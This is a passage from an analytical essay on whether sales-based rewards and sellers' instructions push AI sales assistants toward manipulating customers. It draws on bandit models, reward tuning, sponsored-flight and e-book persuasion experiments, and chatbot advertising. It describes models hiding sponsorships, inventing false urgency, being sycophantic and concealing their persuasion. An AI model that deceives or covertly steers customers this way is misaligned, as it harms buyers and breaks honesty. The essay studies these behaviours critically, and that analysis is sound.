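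A language model is therefore slow to learn a lie it rarely tells. In the kettle shop, LinUCB made its first sale from false urgency after about 50 visitors, and the ε-greedy learner after about 1,000. A language model that puts a false deadline in one reply per thousand would need about 50,000 visitors to make its first such sale.

Language models also tend to explore too little when they play bandit games. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, gave three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model 50 tries at games with ten arms. The smallest tried 40% of the arms on average and the two larger ones 65%. With twenty arms, the larger models tried only 45%. They settled early on the best arm they had found and did worse than an upper-confidence rule. Training on the games increased exploration, but not to the best level. These were small and medium-sized models from 2024,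 and stronger ones may explore more. A learner that commits early is less likely to discover a profitable lie, but one that starts with such a lie is also less likely to discover that plain advice would have sold more.

A language model also uses the same weights for everything it writes, whereas LinUCB can keep separate records for each tactic. Rewarding a language model for using false deadlines to sell kettles may make it more likely to exaggerate about toasters, or to mislead someone who isn't shopping. Manipulation can therefore spread to settings where nobody was looking for it. Training in honesty can spread in the same way, so shared weights don't in themselves favour manipulation.

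### Rare sales and long conversations

A sale comes at the end of a conversation, if it comes at all. If an assistant sends eight replies and the visitor buys, the record doesn't show which reply led to the sale. The simplest training methods give all eight the same credit, so a lie in the sixth reply gets no more than the greeting. The learner can still detect the lie's effect by comparing many conversations with and without it, but variation in the other seven replies makes this slower.

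Manzoor, Ascarza and Netzer (2025), in *Learning When to Quit in Sales Conversations*, faced a similar problem with 11,627 sales calls from a European telecoms firm. They judged reinforcement learning with language models too unstable and expensive, so they worked out in hindsight when each salesperson should have given up and trained a model to imitate those decisions. The model never speaks to the customer. On calls it had not seen, it kept 130 of 132 sales while cutting total call time by 36%. They estimate that sales would rise by 33% if staff spent the time saved on new calls.

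So a firm can gain a lot without putting extra pressure on anyone. This weakens the case that pursuing sales leads to manipulation, at least where staff time is scarce. But a chat assistant can talk to thousands of people at once, so it has much less to gain from ending conversations early.

Rare sales slow down the learning of every tactic, honest or not. They also tempt designers to reward something more frequent. Liss, Desmond and Gil Gallego (2026), in *Dynamic Governance of Multi-LLM Agent Systems for Collaborative Conversational Outcomes*, simulated a financial firm's assistant that tries to get website visitors to contact an adviser. With real conversion rates near 10%, they considered the final outcome too sparse a signal, so they scored each turn as

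0.3 × (fall in resistance) + 0.2 × (fall in uncertainty) + 0.1/t + 0.4 × (outcome)

Here resistance is how unwilling the visitor is to contact an adviser, uncertainty is about what the visitor wants, and t is the turn number. Over a conversation, the first term adds up to 0.3 times the total drop in resistance. An assistant can therefore earn reward by wearing a visitor down even if the visitor never contacts an adviser, whereas a plain purchase reward would give it nothing for doing so.

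### How far restraint holds

The strongest reason to expect less manipulation from a language model than from LinUCB is that developers train language models to be honest before sellers use them, while LinUCB initially treats plain advice and false urgency the same. Some sellers also add filters that block certain replies.

The usual tuning method also holds the model near its starting point. As Schmied and colleagues describe it, training maximises the reward minus β times a measure of how far the model has moved from its original version. The operator sets β. If training runs until it can improve no further, the odds of a given kind of reply end up at their original level multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is the extra reward that kind of reply earns. For hurried visitors, false urgency sells to 20% instead of 10%, so r is 0.1. If the model starts by inventing a deadline in one reply per thousand,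 the result depends heavily on β:

| β | Odds multiplied by | Replies to hurried visitors with a false deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7.4 | 0.7% |
| 0.02 | 148 | 13% |
| 0.01 | about 22,000 | 96% |

A model that starts with a one-in-a-million chance of telling the lie would reach only about 2% even with β at 0.01. In practice it would probably not get that far, because it would tell the lie to a hurried visitor about once in ten million conversations and have almost nothing to learn from. Good safety training can therefore keep a purchase reward from having much effect. But if the model starts out only fairly honest and the seller optimises hard, the starting point offers little protection.

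Adding a new reward can also weaken the restraints that existing rewards provide. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes the company's diagnosis that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had helped to weaken the main reward, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Those ratings came from users, not sellers, but adding a purchase reward could weaken the main reward in the same way.

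A filter that blocks false deadlines will still let through "Only two left at this price" when that is true but misleading. If that message increases sales, training on the replies that pass the filter will make it more common.

### A bandit picks the tactic and a language model writes it

Many of these differences disappear in hybrid systems, where a bandit chooses among a few tactics and a language model puts the chosen one into words. Song, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity*, ran one for four weeks with 54 people, most of them students, to encourage them to walk more. It had four tactics: asking people to review their recent activity, stressing the benefits of exercise, stressing the costs of inactivity, and comparing them with others. On a day when the hybrid was in charge, it worked as follows:

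1. The participant reported how confident they felt about exercising, how likely they were to join others, and whether they were thinking more about gains or losses. They also wrote a few lines about their day.
2. The bandit drew a random set of weights from a probability distribution that summed up what it had learned so far. It therefore explored in the same way as the bandit that chose the fitness service's email reminders.
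3. It gave each tactic the score x′β + γ and picked the highest. Here x holds the participant's answers, β is a set of weights that all the tactics share (unrelated to the β above), and γ is a number for each tactic.
4. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI, received the chosen tactic, the answers and the written lines, and composed a message.
5. The participant rated the message from 1 to 5, and the bandit updated its distribution.

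This setup would match the kettle shop if a purchase replaced the rating and sales tactics replaced the four appeals. In step 3, however, the term x′β is the same for every tactic, so it can't affect which one wins. Under the published formula, the bandit learns which tactic does best on average, but not which one suits which buyer. A shop that used this formula would drop false urgency, as the bandit without context did, unless it gave each tactic separate weights.

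Each day the researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five systems, with these results:

| Choice of tactic | Wording | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Fixed template | 2.62 |
| Bandit | Fixed template | 2.76 |
| Language model | Language model | 3.79 |
| Language model with the person's history | Language model | 3.89 |
| Bandit | Language model | 3.79 |

The wording made a large difference and the bandit made almost none, though the templates were much shorter than the model's messages, which may explain part of the gap. *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (Hofer, Song and colleagues, 2026), a second paper on the same trial, found that the language model stressed the benefits of exercise in 60–70% of messages when it chose the tactic itself. The bandits spread their choices more evenly over all four tactics, including stressing the downsides of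 inactivity, which got the lowest ratings. So adding a bandit restores the exploration that language models lack, and people receive messages using tactics that the model would seldom have picked.

The bandit also learned from ratings that people gave before they knew how the system worked. Hofer and colleagues had nine participants rank messages, explained how the systems had produced them, and asked for a new ranking. The rankings changed, and nobody went back to their original order.

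Other researchers have built hybrids to sell things, but so far they have tested them only on simulated buyers. In *Leveraging Language Models and Bandit Algorithms to Drive Adoption of Battery-Electric Vehicles* (2024), Namikoshi, Shamma and colleagues at the Toyota Research Institute used an upper-confidence bandit to choose two of eight themes, such as running costs or status, for a pitch for electric cars. GPT-4 wrote the pitch and played the buyers, who rated their interest in electric cars from 0 to 100 before and after the pitch. Interest rose by 3.0 points when GPT-4 worked alone, 3.6 when the system chose themes at random, and 3.4 when the bandit chose them.

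The bandit's failure to beat random choice is probably weak evidence about persuasion. It had 1,000 tries to test 28 pairs of themes on four groups of buyers, or about nine tries for each combination. After nine tries, its confidence bonus was about 1.2, on a scale where a seven-point difference in interest counts as 0.035. The bonus was so much larger than the differences in interest that the bandit kept trying every pair about equally often.

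Liss and colleagues report a much larger effect. Their upper-confidence bandit chose among four approaches, such as building trust or presenting the arithmetic of compound interest, and a language model conducted the conversation. In about 60,000 simulated visits, the full system got 78.1% of visitors to contact an adviser, compared with 46.1% for a language model with only a prompt. However, the system included a controller that limited how much resistance the simulated visitor could report. Once resistance had begun to fall, the visitor could not report a rise on the next turn. A shop cannot limit its customers' resistance in this way, so the 78.1% is very weak evidence about real people.

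The paper is more useful as a record of what designers choose to reward. Liss and colleagues distinguish between visitors who do what is best from their own point of view, such as using a retirement calculator, and visitors who contact an adviser. They judge the system mainly by whether visitors contact an adviser. The system also did worse with simulated visitors who were grieving, with contacts falling from 90.1% to 65.6%. They attribute this to the system imposing a persuasion strategy when empathy would have been enough.

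The best evidence that choosing tactics can influence people comes from *DiPS* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2026), which describes a program trained to persuade residents to leave before a wildfire. At every turn the program picks one of five strategies, each modelled on how a human operator had dealt with a particular resident, and a language model writes the reply. The program is a multi-step learner, trained on a few hundred recorded dialogues with a reward of 1 on the last turn if the resident agreed to go and 0 on every other turn. So a late and sparse reward need not prevent learning when there are only five strategies to choose from.

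When people played the residents, the system succeeded 79% of the time and did better overall than a language model with no strategy to follow. It had come last in the team's first simulation, and the ranking reversed only after the team rewrote the simulated residents to resist in the ways real people had. This is another reason to give less weight to results from simulated buyers.

In a hybrid shop, the language model's tendency not to lie still limits how often customers hear a lie. Suppose the bandit chooses between a prompt for plain advice and a prompt to create urgency, and the model invents a deadline in one of every ten replies to the second. If its other replies sell as well as plain advice, the urgency prompt sells to 11% of hurried visitors instead of 10%. The bandit will eventually favor the urgency prompt, though a controlled test would need about 15,000 hurried visitors per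 prompt to detect the difference reliably. One hurried visitor in ten then hears a lie. The bandit can't raise that figure, because it only chooses between prompts and doesn't change the model's weights, but a seller could raise it at once by writing a more insistent prompt.

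## The view that the seller's instructions matter more than the learning rule

A company usually steers its assistant with a system prompt, instructions that the language model receives before the conversation starts and that customers don't normally see. If the kettle shop earns more on a £60 kettle than on a £30 one, it can add a line asking the assistant to favour the more expensive one. The next visitor gets the new pitch, whereas LinUCB needed about 50 visitors to make its first sale with the false deadline.

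Some people conclude that anyone worried about manipulation should look first at what the deployer, the company that offers the assistant to customers, tells it to do, rather than at the learning rule. They argue that a capable model has already been trained on a great deal of sales talk, so it can steer buyers once it is told whose interests to serve. Feedback from purchases might make it more persuasive later, but the steering starts without that feedback.

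Several works from 2026 start from something like this position, though they don't set it against the bandit view directly. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) asks whether a model's answer to a political question might depend on which party had paid the company, or on its owners' own bias. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, define commercial influence as

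P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

Here x is a product, u is the user's preferences, c is the situation and π is whatever the company or advertiser does to the assistant. The formula gives the chance that the assistant recommends x with π, minus the chance without it. If a line in the prompt raises recommendations of the £60 kettle from 20% to 50%, the influence is 30 percentage points, and it would be the same if training on purchases had produced the change.

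### Two flights and a sponsor

The main evidence comes from *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 23 models as the assistant on a flight-booking site. The system prompt named some sponsoring airlines and encouraged, but did not order, the model to put their flights first. A customer then asked for help choosing between two flights, and the sponsored one cost nearly twice as much. The researchers picked the sponsors at random, so a model's bias toward a particular airline could not explain the results. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer.

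None of the models received feedback about sales, yet 18 of the 23 models recommended the more expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. This is strong evidence that steering can begin before a model gets any such feedback. But the same instruction affected the models very differently, so their earlier training also matters a great deal. Newer models may behave differently.

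Recommending a more expensive flight is not in itself manipulation. In a second experiment, the customer asked to book with a particular airline that was not a sponsor, and the models often brought up a sponsored alternative anyway. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about price, duration or stopovers. But when the models mentioned the sponsored flight, they left out the sponsorship 65% of the time on average, and the price 21% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never described the sponsored flight more favourably than the one the customer wanted, but it did not disclose the sponsorship in at least 95% of these replies. A customer who thought the suggestion was impartial, and would object if they knew about the deal, has been manipulated in the sense used here, even if every statement was true.

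### The customer's wealth and the seller's commission

On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight 64.1% of the time when details in the request, such as the customer's occupation, suggested wealth, and 48.6% of the time when they suggested poverty. Letting the models reason before answering raised the rate for wealthy customers by 17.5 percentage points and had no clear effect on the rate for poor ones.

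To separate concern for the customer from concern for the company, Wu and colleagues gave models exact figures for the customer's wealth and the commission. They then fitted the formula

P(recommend sponsored) = σ(α + β(cₙ − cₛ)/w + γrcₛ)

In this formula cₛ and cₙ are the prices of the sponsored and ordinary flights, w is the customer's wealth and r is the commission rate. The function σ turns any number into a probability. A high α means the model favours sponsors regardless of these figures, while β and γ measure how much the extra cost to the customer and the commission affect its choice. If the flights cost $1,300 and $600, the extra $700 is 14% of the wealth of someone with $5,000, but only 0.35% for someone with $200,000. Most models responded to the extra cost to the customer, and fewer responded consistently to the commission.

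*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026), a replication, shows the contrast more clearly, though only for gpt-3.5-turbo, an old OpenAI model. At a 20% commission, the model recommended the sponsored flight to 10% of customers with $500 and 90% of those with $200,000. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed how often it recommended that flight by at most five percentage points at any level of wealth.

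A bandit rewarded with the site's earnings would behave differently. Suppose the site makes $20 on every booking, plus a commission on the sponsored flight, and that a recommendation sells the $600 flight to 20% of customers and the $1,300 sponsored flight to 10%. At a 1% commission, recommending the sponsored flight earns $3.30 on average and recommending the cheap one earns $4, so the bandit would learn to recommend the cheap flight. At a 20% commission, recommending the sponsored flight earns $28, so the bandit would switch. The instructed model seems to follow a cue to favour sponsors without calculating which recommendation would earn the seller most.

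When models recommend the sponsored flight less often to poorer customers, the reason may not be concern for their welfare. Models recommended it 21.4% of the time on average when customers could afford only the cheap flight, and Wu and colleagues report that the models had inferred the sponsored flight was unlikely to sell. When customers could afford neither flight, the rate rose to 31.5%.

Changing the instructions did not reliably protect customers. Many models recommended the sponsored flight less often when told to act only in the customer's interest, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini still often recommended it more than 90% of the time. So a company that gives its assistant this instruction still has to check what the assistant does.

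### What a customer's own instructions can do

Maier and colleagues repeated the experiments on ten models with freely downloadable weights and two from OpenAI. The ten open models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials on average, with individual models ranging from 17% to 81%. All ten recommended it more often to wealthier customers, although the gap was statistically clear for only three.

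The exact rates are uncertain because another language model judged what each reply recommended. On the same thousand replies, three judge models gave averages of 47%, 65% and 71%. A separate test of harmful products used keywords instead. When instructed to promote payday lenders, the two OpenAI models mentioned payday lenders or payday loans in all 200 replies to a customer in financial distress. The count included any warnings against these loans, but a manual check suggested there were few.

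Maier and colleagues then added a short request to the customer's message:

| What the customer added | Sponsored flight, ten open models | Sponsored flight, two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
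| List the flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

The paper's title attributes the result to the table, but the request also included an instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and on the open models that instruction worked nearly as well without a table. The instruction works here because the two flights differ mainly in price. Someone who wants a quiet kettle that will last ten years can't give the assistant such a simple instruction, and may not suspect they need one.

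### An audit of a travel agent paid by commission

Liu (2026), in *TourMart*, proposes a way to measure how far an agent's sales messages change what customers accept. The audit is a simulation. A small language model plays a travel agency with instructions to maximise commission, and writes a pitch for a holiday package. A second model, playing the traveller, reads either this pitch or a bare notice giving the price, the commission rate and any extras. It scores how well the trip seems to fit, how far it trusts the offer, how risky the trip seems and how urgent it feels. The traveller accepts if

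(u − p) + m ≥ τb

where u is the value of the trip to the traveller, p its price, b the traveller's budget and τ the share of that budget by which value must exceed price. The effect of the message is

m = λb(0.03 × fit + 0.015 × trust − 0.025 × risk + 0.01 × urgency)

The setting λ controls the message's weight, and κ caps m at a fixed share of the budget. In the main test, λ was 1 and the cap was 5%. For a traveller with £1,000 to spend, raising the fit score by a full point is then worth £30, and the whole message at most £50. A floor also ruled out very bad deals.

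Liu tested 143 offers that were close to the line between acceptance and refusal. One model, playing the traveller, accepted 12 offers with the sales pitch that it refused with the bare notice, and refused one that it accepted with the bare notice, a net gain of 7.69 percentage points for the pitch. With another model the gain was 3.50 points, but there were too few cases for a clear result. In a larger sample of 270, the gain was 2.96 points and statistically clear.

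These figures come from a simulation, although Liu calls the main settings "deployed", so they don't show how far a commission instruction steers real travellers. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of that instruction, because the bare notice discloses the commission and contains no sales language. An assistant told to serve the traveller might also win more acceptances than the notice, so its pitch would be a better comparison. More than half of the agency model's replies to the commission prompt were refusals or hedges, which may have weakened the effect. The formula gives urgency little weight, so the audit can't reveal much about false deadlines.

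The method is still useful because it changes only the message and holds the customer and the offer fixed. A company could run the same comparison with real customers and its actual prompt. Liu also cites two experiments, with 2,012 people in all, in which people who chose books using a chat assistant picked sponsored titles far more often than those who used ordinary search.

### Remedies aimed at the deployer

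People who hold this view mostly want to test and constrain what companies deploy, whatever reward it was trained on. Wu and colleagues call for testing each model separately before a company uses it for advertising, because good behaviour in one model is weak evidence of good behaviour in another. Liu wants travel companies to measure steering in each version they run and disclose the settings that control it. Qiu and Mei want outsiders to be able to identify a commercial intervention, estimate its effect by comparison with a version that lacks it, and contest it, for example by opting out.

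Maier and colleagues have more confidence in teaching customers to ask for comparisons and in independent price-comparison sites. They accept that neither helps much when someone in financial distress takes a bad loan on the spot, and in that case they would rely on the model's safety training.

These remedies would catch a prompt that favours the £60 kettle. They would also catch a manipulative tactic learned from purchases, if the tests included the kind of customers it works on. For example, a test in which every customer has plenty of time would miss a false deadline that the assistant gives only to people in a hurry.

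### What the main assistants learn from

OpenAI's own description of ChatGPT suggests that the system that learns from sales is separate from the one that writes the answers. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* states that ads run on separate systems from the chat model and do not influence its answers. The ads appear below answers on the free and cheapest paid plans. OpenAI began testing them in February 2026, and its *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put their revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August.

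The advertising system does learn from sales. Advertisers can set it to optimize for purchases, as OpenAI's *Conversion-optimized Campaigns* explains. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT ads shift from clicks to conversions* reports that tracking code on advertisers' websites and checkout pages sends results back to OpenAI, which helps the system learn which users and placements lead to sales. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), one language model reads the conversation and nominates ads, an auction decides which ad appears and at what price, and another model writes a neutral introduction.

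This resembles a contextual bandit, with the conversation as the context, the ads as the arms and a purchase as the reward. If the kettle shop submitted a plain ad and one with a false deadline, the system could learn which customers respond to the deadline and show them that ad below an honest answer, unless a reviewer or a user's complaint removed the ad first.

A seller can also sponsor an agent that talks to buyers. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of such agents, called Sponsored Agents, which people can chat with after clicking on a business's ad. The promise that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers doesn't cover how these agents behave. OpenAI had earlier built a checkout within ChatGPT, but MediaPost's *OpenAI Betas Conversion Campaigns* reports that the company abandoned it.

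Qiu and Mei's survey of official documents describes the other companies' practices in May 2026. Google placed ads above, below and, in some markets, within its AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results. Microsoft put ads below Copilot's answers and used the whole conversation to choose them. Both drew these ads from existing campaigns in which automated systems manage bidding and delivery to serve the advertiser's goals. Meta's assistant helped people find products, and Meta could use their chats to personalise ads elsewhere on its platforms. Meta did not disclose in its documents whether sellers could pay for a place in the assistant's replies. Anthropic promised that Claude would carry no ads and that advertisers would not influence its replies. However, a company that builds its own assistant on a Claude model can still write a prompt favouring sponsors, as Wu and colleagues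 did.

That survey doesn't include Amazon. Wu and colleagues list Amazon's shopping assistant among those that must balance satisfying users with making money for the company, but they don't establish whether purchases change what it tells people.

| Relation to sales | Known cases | What remains undisclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Learns continuously from clicks or purchases | ChatGPT's ad selection; probably the automated campaigns behind ads in Google's AI Overviews and Copilot | How much these systems experiment, and which kinds of appeal they learn to show to whom |
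| Trained on past responses | ChatGPT's answers, on users' ratings; a Meta model that writes ads, on past clicks | Whether any general assistant's training has used purchases |
| Instructed by a seller | The models in the flight tests; probably ChatGPT's Sponsored Agents | The sellers' prompts, and whether sales lead to changes in them |
| Advertising kept apart from answers | ChatGPT and Copilot | Whether advertising revenue affects which version of the answering model a company keeps |
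| No advertising | Claude | What other companies ask assistants built on Claude models to do |

The table gives some support to the view that the seller's instructions matter more, because there is no public evidence that a major assistant learns what to say from each purchase. But the table's undisclosed items are the ones that would show whether sales shape the answers more slowly.

### Instructions that survive a sales test

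A seller can arrive at its instructions through a learning rule. If a company tries several system prompts on its visitors and keeps the one that sells most, it acts as a bandit algorithm, with the prompts as arms and sales as the reward. The company learns slowly, choosing a prompt perhaps once a month, but it learns even if its language model never does.

Suppose the kettle shop usually instructs its assistant to give plain advice, and 10% of visitors buy. It then tries a new prompt, instructing the assistant to adapt to each visitor and close the sale before they leave. The assistant invents deadlines for hurried visitors and advises everyone else honestly, which raises the share who buy to 11%. Detecting that difference reliably would take about a month in a shop with 1,000 visitors a day, but a manager can choose a prompt without waiting for a statistically clear result. If the shop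 tests each prompt on only 1,000 visitors and keeps whichever sold more, there is about a three in four chance that it will keep the one that leads the assistant to lie.

A prompt that told the assistant to use the false deadline on every buyer would sell to only 9.2% of them and would probably lose in a sales test. Such tests therefore favour prompts that leave the model to work out which buyers will give in. A prompt of that kind need not mention deadlines, so the manager can approve it in good faith.

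Liu describes sales-based A/B testing as the main way platforms measure their assistants, and points out that it can't distinguish a better match from successful steering, because both produce a booking. Liu doesn't name a company that kept a manipulative prompt for this reason. The closest documented case is the 2025 version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released based on return visits rather than purchases.

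Keeping ads separate from answers doesn't remove this pressure. A company that compared two versions of its model partly on advertising revenue might keep the one that got people talking about things to buy, even though no advertiser had influenced an answer. OpenAI says it puts user trust ahead of revenue. To judge whether it does, outsiders would need to know which measures it uses to choose between versions.

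Slow selection leaves more room for human judgement than LinUCB. Someone can read each prompt before the trial, check what the model writes to hurried visitors and reject a version that lies, however well it sells. This advantage shrinks if a program writes and tests the prompts, as in the marketing system by Feng and colleagues, which adjusts its own prompt towards whatever draws the most response. An auditor who wants to know whether sales shaped an assistant's instructions would need the prompts the company rejected and the results it used to choose between versions.

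## Whether manipulative tactics sell more than plain advice

The argument that rewarding purchases leads to manipulation holds only if a manipulative tactic sells more than the honest alternatives to at least one recognisable group of customers. Most experiments compare a manipulative pitch with a neutral screen or no help. Good advice would be harder to outsell, which limits what each result can prove.

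### Choosing a book with a biased assistant

The most thorough test is the pair of experiments with book buyers that Liu cites. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book, which they expected to receive, from a catalogue of 5,495 with an average price of $7.40. The software randomly selected a fifth of the books it showed each person to treat as sponsored, so a sponsored book was no more likely than any other to suit the reader.

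Each reader used one of five versions of the shop:

- Search: an ordinary results page with the sponsored books at the top and no label.
- Neutral chat: a language model recommended books, with the sponsored ones first, and used the catalogue's own descriptions.
- Open persuasion: the same chat, but the researchers instructed the model to persuade people to pick sponsored books. It was open only in that the model had no instruction to hide its aim.
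- Labelled persuasion: the same again, with a warning beforehand and a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book.
- Concealed persuasion: the model had to persuade people without letting them notice.

Afterwards, readers could keep the book or take a $1 bonus. The researchers then told them about the sponsorship, including which books it covered, and let them decide again.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Detection score | Kept the book | Kept it after the debriefing |
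|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Neutral chat | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Open persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% | 33.0% |

A reader's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that really were promoted. Readers who noticed no bias scored zero, and they account for most of the low scores. Under open persuasion, readers who did notice a bias were right about 80% of the books they named.

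Random picks would have put the first column at 20%. Replacing search with neutral chat added 4.4 points, which could be due to chance, and telling the model to persuade added another 34.4. The five models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235b) did not differ clearly from one another. As in the flight tests, they all steered buyers without any feedback from sales.

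### Running down the alternatives

Salvi and colleagues also looked at how the models persuaded people. They defined eleven tactics and had three language models check every book description for each, counting a tactic only when all three agreed. They then fitted

P(chose a sponsored book) = α + β₁Δ₁ + … + β₁₁Δ₁₁ + terms for the version and the model

Δ measures how unevenly the model used a tactic across the books in a conversation. It is 0 if the model treated all the books alike, and 1 if the model used the tactic in every description where doing so helped the sponsored books and in no others. Each β is the change in the chance of a sponsored choice associated with Δ going from 0 to 1.

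Caveats and warnings about the books that weren't sponsored had the strongest link with success, at 20.9 percentage points. Flat, perfunctory descriptions of those books came next at 18.9 points, followed by tying the sponsored book to the reader's own tastes at 11.8. Superlatives showed no clear link with success, probably because the models used them for nearly every sponsored book. These are correlations, and a reader who was already lukewarm about the alternatives might have drawn more caveats from the model and also have been easier to steer.

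Demonstrably false praise was rare, and only about 3 points more common for sponsored books than for the rest. Plausible claims that nobody could check against the catalogue were much more common, with a gap of 43 points. An assistant in the kettle shop might similarly explain at length why the £60 kettle suits someone who makes tea for a family, then give the £30 one a single line and mention that some people find it noisy. This could be manipulation even if every word were true, as with the undisclosed sponsorships in the flight tests.

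### What a learner would keep

If a seller let LinUCB choose among the three persuasive instructions and rewarded it for sponsored choices, then based on these figures it would settle on open persuasion, because concealment reduced sponsored choices by 20.5 points. To stay unnoticed, the models had to hold back the tactics that worked. The gap in personalisation between sponsored and other books fell from 65 points to 33, and the gap in flat descriptions fell from 42 to 8. Changes in the eleven tactics account for 11.8 points of the 20.5-point drop.

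So a reward for sales does not by itself favour hiding the persuasion. Concealment could still benefit the seller if customers who notice bias shop elsewhere. Concealment reduced the share who noticed by 7.7 percentage points, so it would benefit the seller only if each customer who noticed meant a loss of at least 2.7 sponsored choices. The comparison is slightly weaker than it looks because the researchers ran the concealed and labelled versions about three weeks after the other three.

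The evidence on labels is less clear. Readers who saw a label chose sponsored books less often, by 5.7 points, but with about 400 readers in each group that could be chance. If the difference is real, a trial would need nearly 1,200 readers per version to detect it reliably. A large shop could reach that number in a day, and a learner free to drop the label would then drop it. Either way, the label offered readers little protection, since more than half of those who saw it chose a sponsored book.

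In the last two columns of the table, persuasion changed which book people chose but had no clear effect on how many kept their book rather than take a dollar. Whether an assistant would learn to persuade this way therefore depends on what its reward counts. Suppose the kettle shop makes £20 on the £60 kettle and £5 on the £30 one, and ten visitors in a hundred buy. With plain advice, three of the ten choose the £60 kettle and the shop earns £95. If the assistant disparages the cheaper kettle, six choose the £60 one and the shop earns £140. A reward that counts purchases gives the assistant no reason to steer anyone, since ten people buy in both cases, but a reward that counts profit or sales of a sponsor's product does.

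The finding about total sales is weak, however, because the experiment could only rule out very large effects. The difference in books kept between open persuasion and search could plausibly lie anywhere from −5 to +14 points, and a gain far smaller than the experiment could detect would still be valuable to a shop. Pooling the three persuasive versions gives 38% against 30% for neutral chat, which is suggestive, but nobody planned that comparison in advance.

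### What the debriefing says about endorsement

After the debriefing, the share of people who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each persuasive version, by 3.2 in neutral chat and by 1.2 in search, where the drop could be due to chance. Salvi and colleagues stress that most people who had kept their book still wanted it, which suggests the models had created real interest.

Five points looks small partly because most readers had already taken the dollar. Under open persuasion, 152 people kept their book at first, and 26 of them (17%) gave it up after the debriefing, compared with 10 of 133 (8%) in the search version. If we treat keeping the book as a purchase, about one in six buyers under open persuasion changed their minds after learning how the assistant had influenced them. The persuasive versions' lead over search shrank from about 5 points before the debriefing to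 about 1 after it.

Even that may understate the problem, because the readers could only choose between their book and a dollar. A reader who preferred a different book but thought this one was worth $2 would have kept it. A better test of whether buyers endorse a purchase would let them swap it for another book. On the other hand, some readers may have been reacting to the announcement that the study was about AI manipulation. The figure for those who had seen the labels also fell by 5.0 points, even though they already knew which books were sponsored.

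Asking customers whether they were satisfied would not have exposed the steering. Readers rated the experience of open persuasion 4.16 out of 5, compared with 3.85 for search, but they were no more confident with persuasion than with search that their book was a good fit.

### Higher spending and unnoticed advertisements

Zac and Gal found a similar pattern when they gave 265 participants €15 to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep the change. Some used ordinary search, some asked ChatGPT or Gemini, and some used a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them towards more expensive products. People who used an assistant spent more than those who used ordinary search, by an average of over a euro with the steering version. The products they bought had no better customer ratings.

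Ratings are a crude measure of a T-shirt, and a buyer may have good reasons to pay for a familiar brand. Participants also spent more with the two ordinary assistants than with search, so higher spending isn't proof of manipulation. Those assistants tended to recommend established brands, while Amazon's search favours best-sellers, and this difference raises the prices buyers pay without anyone intending it. Participants trusted the assistants less than search and found the task harder, but a reward based on revenue would count only the spending.

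Tang and Shin (2026), in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads into its responses*, gave 179 people everyday tasks and one of three chatbots: an ordinary one, one that wove undisclosed advertisements into its answers, and one that labelled them. Someone who asked for a diet plan might get a recommendation for a particular calorie-counting app. Half of the people shown labelled advertisements said they noticed no advertising language. The advertisements made the chatbot 3–4% worse at many tasks, but many users preferred the answers with advertisements and found them friendlier and more helpful.

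Tang and Shin measured what people noticed and preferred. Many participants said the chatbot had influenced their decisions, but none of this shows that hidden advertisements sell more. Holtz (2026), in *Generative AI as a market intermediary*, a commentary for a conference at the US Federal Trade Commission, points out that the study's sample is too small to conclude much from the differences it did not find.

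Holtz also discusses a long field trial in which a car marketplace in Asia showed shoppers summaries of customer reviews. Labelling a balanced summary as AI-written increased early engagement but reduced later purchases, compared with leaving the label off. A learner rewarded for clicks might keep the label, while one rewarded for purchases might remove it. Holtz cautions that the trial compared many versions at once, so this pattern may not be general.

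### Dark patterns

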